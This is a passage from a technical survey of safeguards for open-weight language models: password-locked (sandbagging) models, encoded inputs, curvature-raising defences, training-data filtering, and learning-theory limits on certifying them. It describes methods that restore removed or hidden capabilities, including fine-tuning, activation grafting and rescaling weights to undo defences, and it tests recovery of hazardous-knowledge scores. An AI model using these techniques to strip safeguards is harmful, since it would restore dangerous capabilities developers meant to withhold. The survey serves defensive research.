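A longer password would not have helped, because the attacker never has to guess it. Guessing a random 128-bit password would require the same search as finding an AES key, but fine-tuning changes how the model responds to prompts that don't contain the password.

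Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, ran a similar test on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning closed between 90% and 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. Their own method closed 94% to 101% of the gap without changing any weights. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the password, then sets a few of the differences to their unlocked values while the model runs. Two to five pairs of runs were enough to set it up, and pairs from grade-school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge.

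That second method is of limited use to an outsider, because one run in each pair requires the password. A version without the password closed only about 28% of the gap.

Le and colleagues made one lock that did hold by adding circuit breaking. This type of training disrupts the model's internal representations, in this case whenever the password is missing. Neither fine-tuning nor any of their fixed edits recovered more than 19% of the gap. The capability was still in the weights, since the password restored it almost completely. They claim only that the interventions they tested failed, and they cite stronger attacks that have broken circuit breakers used against jailbreaks.

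When the developer adds the lock also matters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers on a toy task with the lock in place from the first step. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the task before being locked, though the number of demonstrations was still small. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons, so the counts for password locks may not apply to hidden abilities in general.

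These results are discouraging for a developer considering such a lock. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the weights. This gives an attacker a head start, and the fourth premise fails. The pattern fits a finding by Jain and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and that further fine-tuning revives them with few examples.

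Cryptography can hide some things in weights far better than a password does. Bogdanov and colleagues have shown that, under standard assumptions about lattices, a network's weights can have properties that its maker knows about and no efficient algorithm can discover. But such a proof applies to a search for one particular secret that somebody put there. A relearning attacker doesn't need to find a particular secret, because many different sets of weights give the right answers. The proof limits what an attacker can read in the released weights, but it doesn't address what those weights will become after 1,000 steps of training on new data.

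### Encoding every input

In the last design, the developer trains the whole model on encoded inputs. The developer hopes that nobody can fine-tune it on ordinary text, because ordinary text is gibberish to the model.

*Preventing AI Misuse* describes an experiment of this kind by Pyone and colleagues. They divided small colour images into square blocks, rearranged the numbers in each block according to a secret key, and trained a classifier on the rearranged images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and how many ways the numbers in one block can be arranged. A classifier trained on ordinary images reached 95.5% accuracy.

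| Side of block | Possible arrangements | Right key | Wrong key | Images not scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | $5\times10^{8}$ | 94.7% | 25.8% | 34.4% |
| 4 pixels | $10^{61}$ | 94.3% | 20.0% | 27.1% |
| 8 pixels | $10^{356}$ | 87.0% | 15.0% | 15.7% |

With blocks of 4 pixels, there are too many keys for an attacker to try them all, but the attacker can choose a new key, scramble some images with it, and fine-tune the classifier on those. According to *Preventing AI Misuse*, doing this with 2% of the original dataset raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. The classifier was still far below 94%, but the attack had made progress without finding the key. Rearranging the inputs is a linear operation, and a network can learn to compensate for it in its first layer.

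A stronger code that stops an attacker from learning from encoded examples would also stop the developer's own training run. With AES applied to the whole image, training fails unless the network contains the key and decodes its inputs. The table shows a mild form of this trade-off, with accuracy for legitimate users about 8 percentage points lower at the largest block size.

The attacker can get encoded examples because ordinary users also need to encode their inputs. Keeping the encoder private would prevent the public from using the model, but if the developer publishes it, the attacker can run Spanish text through it and fine-tune on the output. Sealing the encoder inside trusted hardware doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can still feed it text and record the output. The fifth premise therefore fails, since the design works only if the attacker can't encode the fine-tuning data.

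The solution is to keep the user from reading either the encoder or the weights. A commenter on *Preventing AI Misuse* recommends this for all such schemes. Otherwise, the key and the decrypted weights end up in the memory of a device that the user controls, and the commenter doubts that the schemes improve on encrypting the weights when they aren't in use. In a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, even the operating system can't read the model. Nvidia's H100 chips have a feature intended for this. The commenter calls such environments "only decently secure" and wouldn't rely on them against a nation state. Cryptographic protocols can also run a model without revealing its weights, but Yang and colleagues estimate that they take orders of magnitude more computation than normal use, too much for large language models at scale.

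With sealed hardware, the attacker can use the model but not edit it, which is the situation in which signatures worked. But the release is no longer open, because users can't inspect or change the weights. Sealing also doesn't entirely prevent relearning. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker with enough computing power can distill a model they can only run. If the developer removed Spanish before sealing the model, the copy won't know Spanish either, but it will have ordinary weights, so the attacker can fine-tune it on Spanish text. This takes more computation than fine-tuning the original would have. The attacker may not need to do it if another developer has published a comparable model without the seal.

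## Why missing information and slow training are not hard learning

Most defences for open-weight models use no key. Instead, the developer makes the released weights slow to train, or keeps dangerous material out of the training data so that the weights contain no information about it. Either can lengthen recovery time. But hardness is a property of a class of functions and holds for every learner within the budget, whereas slowness and missing information are properties of one file of weights. An attacker can rewrite that file before training starts and can still build on whatever else the model has learned.

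### Curvature and step size

Take a model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, both equal to 1 at release, and suppose the attacker's loss is

$$L(u,v) = \tfrac12\left(100\,u^2 + v^2\right).$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $u$ by $1-100\eta$ and $v$ by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.02, $u$ overshoots zero by more each time and the loss grows without bound. If $\eta$ is just below 0.02, $v$ shrinks by only 2% per step, so it takes about 230 steps to fall to 0.01. If the 100 were a million, the largest usable step would be 0.000002 and $v$ would take 2.3 million steps to fall that far. The 100 is the curvature (the second derivative) in the direction of $u$, and it limits the step size for both parameters.

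In a network, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and its largest singular value plays the part of the 100. In their paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues start from a classical result about the best possible method that uses only gradients. On a convex loss, this method gets within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda d^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps, where $\lambda$ is an upper limit on the curvature and $d$ is the distance from the released weights to the best ones.

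Pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for the tasks people fine-tune them on, and methods that try to increase $d$ by pushing the weights away have not worked. This closeness is the kind of head start that the fourth premise rules out. Bad local minima could trap the attacker, but they are rare, and finding them is computationally intractable. The defender's remaining option is convergence-rate control, which raises the curvature to slow training without changing the model's outputs.

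The formula describes the worst loss function with a given curvature, and a particular attack may go much faster. In the example with $u$ and $v$, a single step of size 0.01 sets $u$ to zero and cuts the loss from 50.5 to 0.49. Although $v$ has hardly moved, this is enough for an attacker who only needs a loss of 0.5. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) makes this objection to earlier defences that enlarge the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature. Fine-tuning stays fast under such a defence if the harmful gradients near the released weights are large, so the paper's own method, BECON, accounts for both curvature and gradient size.

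### Relearning speeds

Raising the curvature without changing any output is easy. For example, the model $f(x) = wx$, with $w = 1$, gives the same outputs as $f(x) = abx$, with $a = 0.0001$ and $b = 10{,}000$. Adding 0.0001 to $w$ changes the output by 0.01%, but adding the same amount to $a$ doubles it.

SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues' method, does this to whole matrices. It picks a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in certain directions) by a large number $\alpha$, and adds a layer next to each to cancel the change. This takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, scores on standard benchmarks moved by at most about one point.

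To compare SpecDef with earlier defences, they ran relearning attacks on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives the number of training steps it took for accuracy to pass 60%, averaged over three runs. Every model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B except the one trained on filtered data, which is the 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance*. ELM, RMU and NPO are unlearning methods.

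| Model | Accuracy at release | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | not within 510 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | not within 510 | 40 | 46 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | about 300 | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | not within 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 41% | – | not within 510 | 126 |
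| SpecDef, $\alpha = 10{,}000$ | 20% | diverged | diverged | diverged |

TAR's apparent resistance depends heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, its accuracy was still 31% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% in 66 steps. The model without any safeguard needed about a third as many steps, but it also started from a much higher score.

Against SpecDef, the attack broke the model instead of slowly failing to relearn. Perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) doubled within about ten steps, which Rosati and colleagues count as a success for the defender. They also tried three optimizers that adapt to curvature, and the best of these, Muon, still diverged at $\alpha = 100{,}000$.

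Smaller multipliers can speed up the attack. In attacks on gpt-oss-20b that trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, runs with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ ended after 16 steps on average with a mean score of 67%, although at least one of them diverged. The unmodified model took 580 steps to reach 61%. Higher curvature often comes with larger gradients, which speed up training as long as the steps don't overshoot.

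### Undoing the slowdown

In the example, an attacker can multiply $a$ and $b$ to recover $w = 1$. Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef has this weakness. They didn't try to hide the extra layers, because they had found an attack that works on this whole class of defences.

Their limit theorem shows that if the largest singular value in an $n$-layer network is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ without changing the outputs by inserting at most $(k-1)n$ extra linear layers. This works because several moderate factors can replace one huge factor, as in $1{,}000{,}000 = 100\times100\times100$. A companion theorem shows that, with bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions, a defender who keeps the outputs fixed can raise the largest curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, which the attack repairs.

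They tested this on a version of Llama with one defended layer:

- With $\alpha = 10^5$, splitting the multiplier into two factors of about 316 brought accuracy to 62% in 130 steps.
- With $\alpha = 10^6$, three factors of 100 were enough, and accuracy reached 60% in 100 steps.
- With $\alpha = 10^9$, four factors of about 180 were enough, and accuracy reached 61% in 30 steps.

Training still diverged whenever the factors were as large as 1,000, so the attacker needs roughly one extra layer for every further factor of 300 in the multiplier. The largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $10^{38}$, which splits into about 16 factors of this size. By comparison, adding 16 bits to the key of a good cipher multiplies the attacker's work by 65,536.

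Defending every layer makes the defence harder to undo, because moderate factors in many layers compound. SpecDef had already more than doubled the size of a model with 360 million parameters. Undoing $\alpha = 10^5$ required a further fourfold increase in size, and undoing $\alpha = 10^7$ required a tenfold increase, which raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Ten steps had been enough to remove this model's safeguard before the defence, so the defence delays the attacker by minutes.

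Rosati and colleagues conclude that convergence-rate control cannot protect against a determined attacker. They still see a use for it in what they call the safety regime, where the danger is that an ordinary user removes the safeguard by accident.

### Making gradients expensive

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, aim to make attacks more expensive without relying on curvature. Following a standard principle of cryptography, they assume that the attacker knows the method, has the published weights, and lacks only some private information used in the locking. They also assume that the attacker's budget is far below the cost of pretraining a comparable model or distilling one from the locked model's outputs.

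They measure success by a locking factor, which is the fewest GPU hours needed to bring the locked model to a given performance, divided by the fewest needed to bring the original model to the same performance. These hours include any trial runs an attacker needs to find a good learning rate.

By this standard, a secret rescaling is worth almost nothing. Suppose the defender inserts a secret matrix $A$ and its inverse between two linear layers $W_1$ and $W_2$. The product is

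$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1) = W_2W_1,$$

and the attacker can compute it and split it again in a standard way. $A$ cancels, so the attacker never has to find it. With a pseudorandom function, nothing that an attacker can compute cheaply makes the key drop out.

Training the difficulty into the weights doesn't seem to work either. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Sakamoto and colleagues used gradient descent to look for weights that kept the original outputs but were much sharper or much further from the original weights. They tried 29 settings of the trade-off, each with three learning rates, and no run came close to finding such weights, even though rescaling produces them.

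The paper's own method, DLR-Lock, exploits a difference between running a network and training it. A computer running a network can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. To train the network, it has to store or recompute them, because the gradient depends on them. DLR-Lock therefore replaces each feed-forward block in a transformer with a chain of about 140 to 150 very thin layers that computes nearly the same function with about as many parameters.

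On a model with 600 million parameters, the locked version learned more slowly and levelled off at a higher loss. To reach its best result, the locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original needed to match it, and a third more computation per token, so it used $4.8\times\frac43 = 6.4$ times as much computation in total. The measured GPU time was 109 times as long, but Sakamoto and colleagues think this overstates the difference, because it includes the effect of slow code for running the locked model that a provider could replace.

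The lock also harms legitimate users. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 40.3% to 36.8%, and it makes harmless fine-tuning take as much compute as harmful fine-tuning. An attacker can also convert the thin chains back into ordinary blocks. This takes about as much compute as the locking did, but one group can do it once and share the unlocked model.

A factor of 6.4 is a real but small obstacle. If it carried over to the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, the 305 million tokens would become the equivalent of about 2 billion, or 0.4% of the 550 billion used to train the model. The lock is also not known to become exponentially stronger as it grows. For plain fine-tuning, Sakamoto and colleagues derive a factor proportional to the model's width divided by the width of the thin layers. Since a layer can't be thinner than one unit, that ratio can't exceed the model's width.

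### Slowing only the harmful training

SpecDef and DLR-Lock obstruct every kind of fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to publish weights. Several 2026 papers propose methods meant to obstruct only harmful fine-tuning. BECON is designed to keep the model easy to train on benign data while resisting attackers who choose their own training settings within a fixed budget. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports that BECON achieves this in tests that include relearning after unlearning.

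*Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, a follow-up by Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, addresses curvature on particular kinds of data. In their later paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues say the follow-up's convergence guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack. The guarantees depend heavily on those assumptions, since the February theorem applies to an attacker who can rewrite the weight matrices first.

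*Gradient Immunity* (2026) takes a more direct approach by adding a layer that blocks gradients from harmful examples. Continued training on harmless data left the separation between safe and harmful examples in place. The safeguard can survive training on harmful data as long as the layer blocks every harmful example, but it fails once some get through and contribute gradients. Its survival therefore depends on data that the attacker writes, and the attacker also has the layer and can test examples against it.

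None of these defences changes what the attacker has to learn. A parity on 100 bits also produces a very flat loss surface, with the saddle points described earlier. But that flatness comes from the target, and rescaling the starting weights gives the learner no information about which bits matter.

### Leaving the information out

Filtering the training data seems to avoid the problem with reversible tricks, because there is nothing in the weights to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tried two versions of their keyword filter, a strong one that drops every flagged document and a weak one that does the same for most of training. In the last 50 billion tokens of the weak version, a small language model classifies the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones, which roughly halves the share removed in that phase, from 9% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went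 into training.

Both filters left unrelated abilities intact. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the tested defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

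The 126 steps in the table are far fewer than 10,000, but the two papers ran different attacks, so the figures don't contradict each other. Recovery time is the minimum over attacks, so the smaller figure is the one to use. The 60% threshold is even higher than the score of the unfiltered model, which O'Brien and colleagues trained only until it reached about 50% on this test. However, a higher score on multiple-choice questions may partly reflect practice with the format.

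### Zero information and one step

Rosati and colleagues use a model with a single parameter to examine whether the absence of information guarantees anything about recovery time. The input $x$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, the correct label is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $ax$. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 for both inputs. The mutual information between output and label, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is therefore zero.

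The attacker's loss on an example is

$$\tfrac12(ax - x)^2 = \tfrac12(a-1)^2,$$

because $x^2 = 1$. At $a = 0$ the slope is $-1$, so one gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is now right on every input. A single example is enough.

The same construction applies to data filtering. Suppose the model has a second, separate set of parameters for its useful work, and the developer trains only those, on safe data. The released weights are then independent of any harmful dataset, and the attack still takes one step and leaves the useful parameters unchanged. So no formula that takes only these amounts of information as input can guarantee a recovery time of more than one step.

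A network with random weights also contains no information about a hidden 100-bit parity, but a statistical-query learner with a tolerance of 0.001 needs about $10^{24}$ queries to learn it. This network differs from the one-parameter model in how the target relates to the available features. In the one-parameter model, the input is already the answer, and only its connection to the output is missing.

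Information can also be present without helping gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues consider a model that always outputs its one parameter $\theta$. The parameter starts at zero, and the model trains once on a harmful example with a secret label $Y$ of $-1$ or $+1$, then repeatedly on safe examples with label 0. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 safe examples, $\theta$ ends up at about $0.000003\,Y$. The output is close to zero, but its sign reveals the label, so an attacker who looks at the sign needs no training steps. Relearning by gradient descent with the same step size to a loss of 0.005 takes 22 steps, exactly as many as if the model had never seen the harmful example.

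Rosati and colleagues combined missing information and slow training in an experiment with a real language model. They froze Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, and put a small trainable matrix between it and a classifier for news topics. The matrix started at zero, so the output contained no information about the topic. They scaled the features going into the matrix by a factor $s$, which left the released outputs unchanged. At $s = 1$, the attack typically reached 70% accuracy after one step. At $s = 0.02$ it took about 306 steps, and at 0.015 or below it didn't succeed within 500.

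A developer who saw only these runs might wrongly report strong resistance at small $s$, since dividing the learning rate by $s^2$ restores the fast run exactly, step by step. The gradient vanishes permanently only at $s = 0$, and an attacker willing to edit the weights could then replace the zeros.

### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues next tested whether the advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models depends on such a choice of scale. In a transformer, each attention head compares vectors called queries with vectors called keys, and only their products affect the output. Multiplying all queries by $\alpha$ and dividing all keys by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the model's output unchanged.

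Rescaling does change how the model trains. In the simplest case, with one query weight and one key weight both equal to 1, a small gradient step changes their product in proportion to $1^2+1^2 = 2$. After rescaling by 8, the weights are 8 and ⅛, and the same step changes the product about 32 times as much. Depending on the step size and the rest of the network, this can speed up training or make it overshoot.

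The attack fine-tuned all parameters on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, using plain SGD at one fixed learning rate, and tested the model on 100 other questions. The table gives averages over three runs that differed only in the order of the questions.

| Model | Scale $\alpha$ | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new questions | Median steps to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
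| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model train more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues even call the filtered models' tamper resistance an artifact of how the developer happened to represent them.

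The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Training accuracy can come from memorizing, and on new questions the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0, so about 40% of it remained. Every run used the same 100 test questions, few enough that the remaining 6 points could be noise, as could part of the improvement. Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the filtered model to make it train faster, but not the unfiltered one. If rescaling speeds up the unfiltered model too, filtering may keep its advantage. The paper is a preprint, and its attack is far shorter than the 10,000-step attacks of O'Brien and colleagues.

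The narrower conclusion is sound. The number of training steps measured on the published weights isn't a property of the function the model computes, because an attacker can convert those weights, in one pass and with no data, into others that compute the same function. A certificate has to hold for the fastest-training weights that the attacker can reach.

### What a head start does to a theorem

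The same paper measures a head start most directly in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. The task was to tell world news from business news, and an attack counted as successful if it reached 75% accuracy with a low enough loss.

| Starting weights | Steps to success |
|---|---|
| Random | over 1,000 |
| Pretrained, never adapted to the task | 75 |
| Adapted to the task, then unlearned | 252 |
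| Adapted, then unlearned (one run) | 280 |
| The same run after rescaling queries and keys | 25 |

General pretraining alone made the task at least 13 times as fast to learn, even though the model had not yet been trained on it. BERT's original training text may have contained news, so the model may already have known something about the subject. The unlearned model relearned the task more slowly than the never-adapted model learned it, but in the one run tested, rescaling more than reversed this slowdown. The comparison between these two models is rough because the never-adapted model was also much worse than the unlearned one at other news topics.

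The usual hardness theorems describe a learner that starts from random weights, and starting from better weights can make learning much faster. For example, the earlier parity on 10 of 1,000 bits takes over 8,000 years to find by brute force at a trillion tests per second. If the released network has a million units and one of them computes the parity of 7 of the 10 relevant bits, the attacker can multiply the labels by each unit's output in turn and check whether the result is a parity on three bits. That takes about $1.7\times10^{14}$ tests in all, or under three minutes at the same speed. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so the useful unit's output is statistically independent of the label, and a developer who tested each unit for information about the label would miss it.

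For parities it is possible to say exactly what the theorem needs. The statistical-query bound of about $2^n t^2$ holds because every one of the $2^n$ subsets is equally likely. Suppose instead that, for somebody who has studied the released weights, no subset has a probability above $2^{-h}$. The same proof then gives about

$$2^h\,t^2$$

queries. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, weights that reveal nothing about the subset leave $h = 100$ and the bound of $10^{24}$. If they narrow the subset down to $2^{40}$ equally likely possibilities, the bound falls to about a million. In the one-parameter model only one target was ever possible, so $h = 0$ and the bound says nothing.

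A pseudorandom function with a fresh random key passes this test easily. If the developer made the weights without using the key, an attacker without the weights could in principle have made them too, by repeating the training run. Starting from the released model therefore saves a learner only the computation used in pretraining. For the models of O'Brien and colleagues, that computation is negligible next to a security level of $2^{100}$ operations. No amount of general ability in the weights gives a useful head start on learning such a pseudorandom function.

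The same accounting leaves nothing for a capability that models pick up from ordinary text. Suppose somebody proved that no training run cheaper than $B$ can produce the capability. An attacker who starts from the filtered model then has to spend at least

$$B - C_{\text{filtered}},$$

where $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the cost of training that model. But the unfiltered model did learn the capability, so $B$ can't exceed the cost of training it. O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on the same number of tokens, so the two costs are equal and the guaranteed extra cost is zero. A lower bound for learning from scratch, however good, can't certify this release. (The true extra cost may still be large.)

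A useful theorem would have to start from the released weights and assume that nothing the developer left in the model, including abilities in neighbouring subjects, brings it much closer to the target. Rosati and colleagues add that, for gradient attacks, the theorem would have to prove a limit on the attacker's progress at every point along every allowed path of training, and for every equivalent version of the weights the attacker can reach. Measuring gradients at release isn't enough, because fine-tuning changes the network's internal features, and the gradients change with them.

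## Training data that make hard functions easy to learn

An attacker chooses both the starting weights and the training data. The lower bounds for parities apply to a learner that receives only random inputs with their final answers, and the fifth premise is that an attacker has no better data. But examples can also show the steps that lead to the answer, which researchers call intermediate supervision, and this removes nearly all of the difficulty of learning parities.

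### A parity with its steps shown

Suppose the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7 out of eight, and the input is 11001001. The bits at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. An ordinary example gives only the label, 0. A worked example gives the running parity after each hidden bit, which is 1, then 0, then 0.

Each running parity is the previous one plus a single input bit (adding without carrying), so each step involves only two bits. A learner can add two neighbouring running parities to get the input bit that was added between them, then look for the input position that has this value in every example, since a wrong position matches only half the time.

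For 10 hidden bits out of 1,000, the learner compares 1,000 positions at each of 10 steps, or 10,000 comparisons. With 30 worked examples, the chance that any wrong position fits all of them is below 1 in 100,000. Without the steps, the learner would have $2.6\times10^{23}$ subsets to search. The reduction is just as large for a learner that uses only averages, because the right position has a correlation of 1 with the missing bit and every other position has a correlation of 0. The learner can tell them apart even if each average is off by as much as 0.4. For a random 100-bit parity, it needs at most 10,000 queries instead of about $10^{24}$.

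Wrong labels don't protect the defender either. If each running parity is independently wrong 10% of the time, the sum of two neighbours is still right 82% of the time, and a few hundred examples are enough to identify the right position at every step. By contrast, the best known methods for learning a dense 1,000-bit parity from noisy final answers alone are far from feasible.

### Learning with the steps, then without them

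Neural networks can also learn from such steps. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in 2022 that when the training data include intermediate results, networks can learn some tasks that they can't feasibly learn from answers alone. The task has to split into a moderate number of simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier results.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that transformers can learn parities efficiently when the training data include a chain of thought, the intermediate results a model writes out before its answer. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out that the trained model still has to write out every step each time it runs. They proved that a simplified transformer can avoid this by first learning a parity from explicit steps and then learning to compute it directly.

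Their network has one layer of attention, which adds up the input bits with adjustable weights. A fixed function then maps even sums to 0 and odd sums to 1, and interpolates linearly between integers. If the weights are 1 for the hidden bits and 0 for all others, the output is the hidden parity.

Training has one phase for each hidden bit. In the first phase, the data include all the running parities, and the network learns to produce each from the one before. Each later phase removes the earliest remaining running parity from the data and trains the network to compute the next one directly from the input. Suppose the network can already compute the parity of the first four hidden bits and must now produce the parity of the first five. Its output is wrong exactly when the fifth hidden bit is 1, so its errors correlate with that bit and no other. Ordinary parity examples don't give this kind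 of feedback.

In each phase, the theorem requires gradient steps in proportion to the input length $d$ and a fresh batch of at least about $d^3$ examples, up to constants and a logarithm. Ignoring those factors, learning 50 hidden bits out of 100 takes about 5,000 steps and 50 million examples in total. The final network is correct on every input, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

Much of the solution is built in, because the fixed function already computes parities and training only has to find the relevant bits. The proof also rounds the weights to whole numbers after each phase, though the experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues worked without rounding.

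They also tested a more ordinary network, with two layers of ReLU units and nothing about parity built in. The inputs had 25 bits, 12 of them hidden, and 10% of the final labels were wrong. Eleven extra inputs held the running parities as hints. During training the researchers replaced the hints with zeros one by one, beginning with the last, until the network had to predict from the 25 bits alone. This worked, and training without hints from the start failed. Drawing each example at random from one of the stages worked as well, so the order wasn't essential. (There are only about 5.2 million possible subsets here, which a laptop could check in seconds. The failure without hints reflects the weakness of gradient descent on parities.)

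A related set of experiments concerned running totals modulo a fixed number, for sequences of up to 25 inputs. Transformers trained only on the final total failed, while those trained on every intermediate total succeeded. When the researchers gradually removed the intermediate totals, many runs still learned to give the final one directly, but the results were fragile:

- Models that had absorbed the steps did worse on inputs from a different distribution than models that still wrote them out.
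- Prime moduli were noticeably harder. Totals modulo 11 or 13 were harder to absorb than totals modulo 14, 15 or 16.

Neither problem matters much to an attacker, who can simply let the model write out its steps.

### Partial credit

Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The model produces its own steps, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, a parity is as hard to learn as before, because a chain of steps that uses the wrong bits still reaches the right answer half the time.

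In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to train with a curriculum, a plan that moves from easier tasks to harder ones. Their small transformer picks one input bit after another and keeps a running parity. It can already add two bits, so training adjusts only the attention that determines which bit comes next. One curriculum starts with short chains of these steps and lengthens them. The other gives the model the first part of the correct chain and shortens this hint over time.

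The table gives the number of samples at which fine-tuning converged. Both curricula converged at the same point.

| Input bits | Hidden bits | Possible subsets | With a curriculum | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 76 | 1,600,076 |
| 16 | 2 | 120 | 120 | 1,100,120 |
| 32 | 2 | 496 | 260 | not within 32,000,260 |

In the second row, the curriculum reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 9,000. But anyone with 20 clean labelled examples could test all 120 subsets and almost certainly find the right one. The 1.1 million samples therefore reflect how inefficient this form of training is when the reward covers only the final answer, not how hard the parity is to find.

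The learning rates were also extremely large, at $10^{10}$ with a curriculum and $2\times10^{12}$ without one. When Bu and colleagues used an ordinary learning rate on the 8-bit problem, training was still much faster with the curricula under all four optimizers they tried. Without a curriculum, training progressed slowly under two of the optimizers and barely at all under the other two.

Under their theorem, training on final answers takes at least $d^{2k+2}$ samples for $k$ hidden bits out of $d$, while a curriculum takes at most $(k+1)d^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 hidden bits out of 1,000, these bounds are $10^{66}$ and about 11 million. The lower bound applies to one plain gradient method, and Bu and colleagues note that it does not cover Gaussian elimination.

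The curriculum requires knowledge of the hidden bits, which the sample counts don't measure. To train on chains of length three, someone has to score the model's output against the parity of the first three hidden bits, and only someone who knows those bits can do that.

The curricula's advantage nearly disappeared on realistic tasks. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on number puzzles, mathematics problems and a block-stacking game. They counted a problem as solved if any of $K$ attempts succeeded, and averaged the results over values of $K$ from 1 to 256. The original model scored 13.4%, ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 26.9%, and the two curricula reached 29.0% and 28.5%. The difference may be small partly because the ordinary runs also included easier problems. On two of the three tasks, they drew evenly from all the difficulty levels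 available for training, much like the mixture of stages that worked for Tsilivis and colleagues.

### Choosing the inputs

An attacker who has only final answers can still learn some functions easily by choosing the inputs. For example, if only one input bit is 1, the label of a noiseless parity is 1 exactly when the parity includes that bit, so 1,000 queries, one for each bit, reveal any parity on 1,000 bits.

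Noise makes this only slightly harder. The attacker takes a random input, flips one bit, and asks for the labels of both versions. Without noise, the labels would differ exactly when that bit is relevant. With 10% of the labels wrong, each pair gives the correct answer 82% of the time, and a majority vote over about 35 pairs per bit identifies which of the 1,000 bits are relevant with 99% confidence. This works even if repeating a query always returns the same wrong label, because each pair starts from a new input.

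A neural network can benefit from such choices during ordinary training. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a parity of 10 hidden bits out of 20, using only final answers. In phase $i$, only the first $i$ input bits varied, and the rest stayed at a value that doesn't affect the parity. Each new phase therefore added at most one relevant bit to the parity the network had already learned. Each phase also gave the network one more "thought", an internal vector that it computes and feeds back to itself before answering.

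Over 20 runs, this network was nearly perfect in all 20 phases. With the same sequence of data but no thoughts, accuracy fell steadily as more hidden bits were involved. Without the sequence or the thoughts, it stayed at 50%. So this small network needed room for intermediate computation as well as the right inputs. But nobody had to write down the steps or know which bits were hidden. The attacker only needs somebody to label inputs the attacker chooses.

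The method also worked on a task less artificial than parity. In each problem, the model saw two tree-shaped networks of 20 nodes and had to pick which of two candidate nodes was connected to a given starting node. Training began with short paths and moved on to longer ones.

| Training method | Shows intermediate nodes? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no curriculum or thoughts | no | 48.3% |
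| Thoughts without a curriculum | no | 47.8% |
| Curriculum without thoughts | no | 49.0% |
| Written-out paths | yes | 63.5% |
| Curriculum with thoughts supervised at each step | yes | 99.9% |
| Curriculum with thoughts, answers only | no | 99.9% |

Gatmiry and colleagues reached 95% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, after 51 passes through the data. The best method that supervised each step took 132 passes. For this problem, training on easier questions was an adequate substitute for training on worked solutions.

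### Positive distribution shift

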